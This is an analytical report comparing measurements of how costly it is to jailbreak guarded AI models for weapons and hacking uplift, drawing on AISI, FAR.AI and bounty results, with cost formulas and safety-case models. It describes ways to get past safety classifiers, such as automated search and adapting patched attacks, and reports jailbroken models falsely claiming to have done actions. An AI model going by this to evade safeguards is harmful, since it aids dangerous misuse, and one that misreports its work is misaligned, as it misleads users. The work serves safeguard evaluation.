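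The difference between the models is greatest for someone who can't spot wrong answers. If a project needs ten correct answers, the chance of getting all ten is 0.742^10, or about 5%, with the undamaged model. With the heavily damaged one it is 0.323^10, or about 0.001%, roughly 4,000 times lower. A 2% loss of accuracy, like that of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking under AISI's attack, would reduce the chance by only about 18%. These figures assume independent errors and no retries, so they probably exaggerate the gap.

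When a jailbreak is very cheap to find, even a large loss of ability provides little protection. Each of FAR.AI's $58 jailbreaks got Grok 4.5 to answer at least 54 requests. That is at most $1.07 per answer, or about $3.30 per correct answer if only 32.3% were correct.

### Compliance, accuracy and use by a novice

Cost studies often don't separate whether the model complied, whether its answer was accurate, and whether a novice could use it. Scoring methods differ in which of these they measure.

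| Scoring method | Compliance | Accuracy | Use by a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | Roughly | No | No |
| Moderation classifier | Roughly | No | No |
| Rubric of harmful details | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Questions with known answers | Yes, if refusals are counted separately | Yes | No |
| Trial with novices | No | Indirectly | Yes |

The first two methods are poor measures even of compliance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless. A moderation classifier looks for harmful content, so it can flag toxic text that doesn't answer the question and miss a harmful answer written in neutral language.

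A jailbroken model may also claim to do things it can't. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models that researchers had retrained not to refuse. The models appeared to comply whether or not they could fulfil a request, and one claimed to have completed an action it had no tools for. A grader that looked only for willingness would count these responses as successes.

Rubrics, which Anthropic's bounties and FAR.AI both use, are stricter because a confused model will probably leave out some of the required details. Costs measured with rubrics therefore already include part of the jailbreak tax. But the rubrics are based on another model's answers, so they may give credit for a mistake that model usually makes.

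Timm and colleagues say they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. The people who checked FAR.AI's automated grader were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons. For technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, but no specialist checked it. Timm and colleagues argue that lost ability would not change their ranking, because they found many more jailbreaks on some models than on others. That argument is convincing for the ranking, but it is less clear that the jailbroken answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were accurate, since the evidence that the loss of ability is shrinking comes only from Claude models.

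AISI's figures for expert hours come closer to measuring the effort needed to get accurate answers, because Davies's definition of a universal jailbreak and AISI's standard for a strong one both include accuracy.

Even accurate answers may not be enough for a novice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a jailbreak may be unnecessary for questions like these.

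Laboratory work is a harder test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models for eight weeks. The tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the models' safety classifiers were off. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

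With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. Participants with AI models got further through most of the procedures, and a later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Developers have since released stronger models. But a jailbreak that only got past the classifiers on those mid-2025 models would have given novices no more help than the participants already had.

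## The measurements compared, before and after classifiers

After developers added classifiers in 2024 and 2025, the best-guarded AI systems became much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse. Experts who had needed about ten minutes on one system needed several hours on others, and a reasonable estimate is that the time required rose by a factor of a few tens. Classifiers probably account for much of the increase, but nobody has published a test in which the same people searched for a universal jailbreak on the same model with and without them. Some products show no sign of an increase. In May 2026, FAR.AI's researchers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes with a public prompt.

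### The results side by side

In the table, "half detail" means that an answer had to contain at least half the technical detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the figures includes a measured cost for replacing banned accounts.

| Date | System | Field | Bar for "universal" | Attacker and access | Result | Find or lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Prototype classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | 10 of 10 questions, half detail | 183 active bounty testers, told which answers passed | None in about 4,720 collective hours | Lower bound |
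| 2024–2025 | Unnamed earlier system | Biological | Close to unguarded accuracy | AISI expert, public weakness | 10 minutes | Find |
| Six months later | Unnamed later system | Biological | Close to unguarded accuracy | AISI expert, new attack | Over 7 finder's hours | Find |
| February 2025 | Deployable classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical | 8 of 8 questions | 339 public participants, instant grading | One in about 3,700 collective hours | Find |
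| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 | Biological | Useful answers past every layer | 19 biologists | None in about 380 collective hours | Lower bound |
| November 2025 | Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biological | Anthropic's bounty standard | AISI's automated search, no bans | 660,000 queries, $330 | Find |
| November 2025 | GPT-5's input classifier | Biological | Scored by share of harmful detail | AISI's automated search, no bans | 800,000 queries, $210 | Find |
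| Reported 2026 | Separate classifiers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | CBRN | 8 of 8, half detail | Bounty testers, query credits | 27 finder's hours (average of four) | Find |
| Reported 2026 | Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | 8 of 8, half detail | Bounty testers, query credits | 100 finder's hours | Find |
| Reported 2026 | Two-stage system, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | 8 of 8, half detail | Bounty testers, free queries | None in 569,000 queries | Lower bound |
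| Reported 2026 | Production system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN | 8 of 8, half detail | Bounty testers, free queries | None in 1,736 collective hours | Lower bound |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Not stated | AISI experts | About 6 hours | Find |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CBRN, hacking, terrorism | Over 99% of requests answered | FAR.AI specialists | 15 minutes (public attack), 45 and 150 (new attacks) | Find |
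| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Probably hacking | Not stated | Bounty testers | None in over 1,000 collective hours | Lower bound |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Five fields | 75% of 72 requests in one field | FAR.AI's random search, existing toolkit | $58 in query charges per find | Find |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five fields | 75% of 72 requests in one field | FAR.AI's random search, existing toolkit | $278 in query charges per find | Find |
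| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five fields | 75% of 72 requests in one field | FAR.AI's random search, existing toolkit | More than $14,200 (doubtful) | Lower bound |

Few pairs of rows can be compared directly, because most differ in the attacker, the model and the bar at once. By the zero-finds rule, the minimum average is about 1,570 hours per find for the prototype, 580 for the production system, 330 for Fable 5 and 127 for GPT-5. The order of these lower bounds reflects how long people tested each system, and is almost no evidence of which was strongest.

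### Hours converted to dollars

The next table prices an hour of work at $100. Schneier's $125 would raise every figure by a quarter.

| Measurement | Finder's hours | Cost | Collective hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system | 10 minutes | $17 | Not published | |
| AISI, later system | 7 | $700 | Not published | |
| Separate classifiers | 27 | $2,700 | Not published | |
| Production system (partial jailbreak) | 30 | $3,000 | 1,736 | $173,600 |
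| Exchange classifier | 100 | $10,000 | Not published | |
| February 2025 challenge | At most 336 | At most $33,600 | 3,700 | $370,000 |

Counting the collective cost instead of the finder's cost changes the result more than most differences between systems do. The collective cost is 58 times the finder's cost for the production system and at least 11 times for the February challenge.

Finder's hours give the price for a buyer who already knows whom to hire. A buyer who can't tell good jailbreakers from bad ones also pays for the failures:

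expected hours per find = h + q × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here h is the time a successful person needs, q is the time an unsuccessful one spends before giving up, and p is the share of people who succeed. Suppose h is 30 hours and q is 20. If one person in 50 succeeds, finding a jailbreak takes 30 + 20 × 49 = 1,010 hours on average, or $101,000 at $100 an hour. If the buyer can pick people who each have a one-in-five chance of success, it takes 110 hours, or $11,000. Most of the cost in this example comes from not knowing in advance who will succeed.

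Up to late 2025, AISI's experts had succeeded against every system whose safeguards they attacked, so the two ways of counting should produce similar results for those tests. $700 is therefore a better guide to what a proven specialist costs than any bounty total.

An attacker working alone pays no wages. The 100 hours would take them two and a half weeks of full-time work, and they would spend the $10,000 only if they hired somebody.

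### What changed when classifiers arrived

The useful comparisons are those that hold something fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What changed | Rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replay of bounty queries | Model and attacks | Prototype classifiers added | 28-fold, per answer |
| Anthropic's computer-generated attacks | Model and attacks | Deployable classifiers added | About 20-fold, per answer |
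| AISI, two systems six months apart | Testing team | The whole system | About 40-fold, per universal jailbreak |
| AISI, biology and other requests | Model and testing team | Field | About 30-fold, per universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI's random search | Attacks | Company and model | At least 21-fold, in share of attacks that work |
| Anthropic's later bounties | Roughly, the bounty format | Classifier design and model | 3.7-fold, per serious weakness, possibly chance |

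Anthropic's replay and its computer-generated attacks best isolate the effect of classifiers, but they count single answers, and nobody adapted the attacks after a failure. Converting their ratios into a cost per universal jailbreak requires assuming that every attack either works on a whole field or fails on all of it. A 20-fold fall in successes would then mean trying 20 times as many attacks. The increase would be larger if classifiers also made the surviving attacks fail on part of the field, and smaller if the attacker learned from each blocked attempt.

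Tests with quite different faults give ratios between 20 and 40, which is the main reason to believe in an increase of a few tens of times. A range of 10 to 100 times seems sensible, though this is a judgement, not a statistical interval. AISI's comparison of two systems, taken alone, is compatible with almost no increase. The estimate applies to experts attacking biology safeguards on the best-guarded products.

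Other fields have no good figure from before classifiers. Nobody has published a timed search for a universal hacking jailbreak on an older version of the products that now resist one for hours, and Anthropic did not run its chemical-weapons challenge on a model without classifiers. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained easy to jailbreak in every field FAR.AI tested except biology.

It is also unclear whether the time the strongest attackers need has kept rising. AISI took over seven hours to find a biology jailbreak in the harder system it tested in 2025 and about six to find a hacking jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and it often broke GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards within hours. Anthropic says pre-launch tests showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. Governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours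 in total on those tests, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for an earlier model.

### Training, patching and account bans

In Anthropic's replay, ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, so an attacker needed about 14% more attempts per answer. Newer refusal training may be much more effective, and could explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to FAR.AI's jailbreak attempts on chemical topics.

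The closest evidence on patching comes from a test before the launch of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked earlier and missed attacks fell fourfold. The release candidate was also a different classifier, so patching may explain only part of the drop.

Nobody has measured how account bans affect the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Under plausible assumptions about bans, replacement accounts for AISI's automated search would cost between $1,440 and $990,000. The cost of attacking a live product could therefore be close to the measured cost or many times higher.

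If the layers' effects simply multiplied and classifiers contributed a factor of 20 to a 40-fold total, everything else would contribute a factor of two. If classifiers contributed a factor of five, as estimated from OpenAI's own measurements, everything else would contribute a factor of eight. But these numbers come from different products, and the layers interact, because a disguise that fools a classifier may also confuse the model.

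A direct experiment would give matched teams the same model with and without classifiers, and record the hours each person spent searching. If jailbreaks are found at a constant rate on each version, ten finds on each would estimate the ratio of average search times to within a factor of about 2.5, at 95% confidence. At 27 hours per find, the ten finds on the version with classifiers would cost $27,000 for the successful searchers' time, plus the cost of the time spent by everyone who failed. A company that offers tens of thousands of dollars for a single jailbreak could afford this.

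### Novices, skilled individuals and funded teams

In this field, "novice" can mean someone new to the dangerous subject or someone new to jailbreaking. Clymer and colleagues use the first meaning: a person with little or no experience of the subject and less than $30,000. Such a person might still be very good at jailbreaking. Anthropic's draft severity scale has separate scores for how much a jailbreak helps experts in hacking and how much skill with AI models an attacker needs to use it.

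For someone who is new to both and relies on public techniques, the most relevant results are FAR.AI's random search and the tests that reused a public jailbreak. On weakly guarded products, finding a working jailbreak can take a few minutes or a few hundred dollars. These figures may be too low for someone who only copies public prompts. Companies block prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work less well and adapted most of their techniques. Experts also ran the timed tests with public jailbreaks. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a novice would probably need somebody else's private jailbreak for those models.

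The bounties are the best evidence of how much effort a skilled individual needs. Successful testers reported spending 27 to 100 hours. Hiring someone for that long would cost $2,700 to $10,000, well within the $30,000 limit. But those testers could check their progress in ways a real attacker can't. Clymer and colleagues describe a stricter design that heavily penalises each wrong answer a tester submits, because someone who follows bad instructions loses time. None of the published bounties works this way, so the reported hours probably understate the effort an equally skilled attacker would need working alone.

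AISI's automated search is the closest match for a funded team. Building it from scratch and replacing banned accounts would cost roughly $142,000 to $355,000 at $100 an hour, under the same assumptions as before. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system with automated tools are also comparable to a funded team, but their hours are unpublished.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A jailbreak is worth less if the developer soon blocks it:

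cost per day of use = search cost ÷ days until the fix

A $10,000 jailbreak that works for five days costs $2,000 a day. One that works for 200 days costs $50 a day.

Little evidence has been published on how quickly jailbreaks are patched. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers "within days to weeks" of a discovery, depending on the threat, but later fixes took longer than it had hoped. The repair with the clearest dates is for the narrow Fable 5 jailbreak found at Amazon. The American government acted on the finding on 12 June 2026, and by 30 June, 18 days later, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique. That is probably faster than usual, since the model was offline and Anthropic was working with the government to get it back online. Anthropic has since said it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

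Some jailbreaks last much longer. The public prompt that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already circulated for use against an earlier DeepSeek model. AISI's ten-minute result also depended on a public weakness that the developer had not fixed. No company has published a median time to fix a jailbreak, which would be more useful than any single case.

The measured time starts when the developer learns of the jailbreak, so a jailbreak kept private may work for longer. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic to look for jailbreaks that its live classifiers missed. These can't stop an answer in progress, but they could reduce how long an unreported jailbreak keeps working. Anthropic has not published how quickly they find such jailbreaks.

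An attacker also may not have to start over after a fix. One of Anthropic's methods uses a language model to generate many variations of a reported attack and trains a classifier on them. Anthropic's research found that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks but has a smaller effect on different ones. Timm and colleagues likewise found that the idea behind a public prompt can still work in new wording.

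Suppose a project lasts 12 weeks, the first jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, and the developer fixes each jailbreak after two weeks. The attacker then needs six jailbreaks. If every search starts from nothing, they take 600 hours and cost $60,000 in hired labour. If the attacker can adapt the old jailbreak in ten hours after each fix, the total is 150 hours and $15,000. Clymer and colleagues' attacker, who has $30,000, could afford the project only in the second case, even though the developer fixes jailbreaks equally quickly in both.

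### From search time to deterred attempts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability from those meant to show that safeguards control a model that has it. Clymer and colleagues build a case of the second kind, using search time to estimate harm.

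Specialists first estimate how many attempts people make each year, how much damage a success does, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Tests of the unguarded model supply the chance of success after a given time and Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per hour. Red-teaming supplies E(r), the time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered. The central step moves each point on the unguarded model's curve to a later time:

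chance of success after r/Q + E(r) hours with safeguards = chance after r/Q hours without them

Expected annual harm is the number of attempts × the damage per success × the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers persist. Subtracting the harm expected without an AI assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

A simplified example shows how the published hours would affect the number of successful attempts. It assumes that every attacker with an unguarded assistant would succeed after some fixed amount of work. It also assumes that attackers are willing to spend 320 hours (eight working weeks) on average, with the same chance of giving up in each hour. If a universal jailbreak takes E hours to find, the added work stops a share 1 − e^(−E/320) of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

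| Time to find the jailbreak | Successful attempts prevented |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.05% |
| 7 hours | 2% |
| 30 hours | 9% |
| 100 hours | 27% |
| 3,700 hours | Over 99.99% |

The safeguards therefore look weak if a developer enters the finder's hours and almost perfect if it enters the collective hours. The 3,700-hour row also overstates the protection, because an attacker facing that long a search would work without the assistant. If the assistant saves 300 hours of work, 39% of these attackers would persist long enough to succeed without it, so safeguards on the assistant could stop at most 61%.

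An average search time isn't enough either. Suppose half of attackers need 10 hours and the other half need 1,000. Using the average of 505 hours gives an estimate that safeguards prevent 79% of successes, but calculating each half separately gives 49%. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by collecting a curve for every tester, including those who fail, and combining the curves into a distribution. They also grade each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and add time for bans. None of the studies in the comparison table has published results in that form.

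The weakest input is probably how long attackers will persist, which comes from expert judgement. If the average were 1,000 hours instead of 320, a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find would reduce successes by about 10% instead of 27%. Time is also the only obstacle in the model, though fear of arrest or a shortage of money might stop some people whom an extra week of work would not. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious values. They warn that too much caution could lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

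Sharing is a more serious problem for any estimate based on search time, because once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, later attackers can skip the search. Clymer and colleagues account for this by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below it. The 18-day Fable 5 repair would meet that one-month deadline, but a developer would miss it if a public jailbreak kept working from one model to the next.

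The three-month figure assumes that attackers need weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, and they leave that case unsolved. This case may matter most for hacking, where a single working exploit can do damage before any patch arrives.
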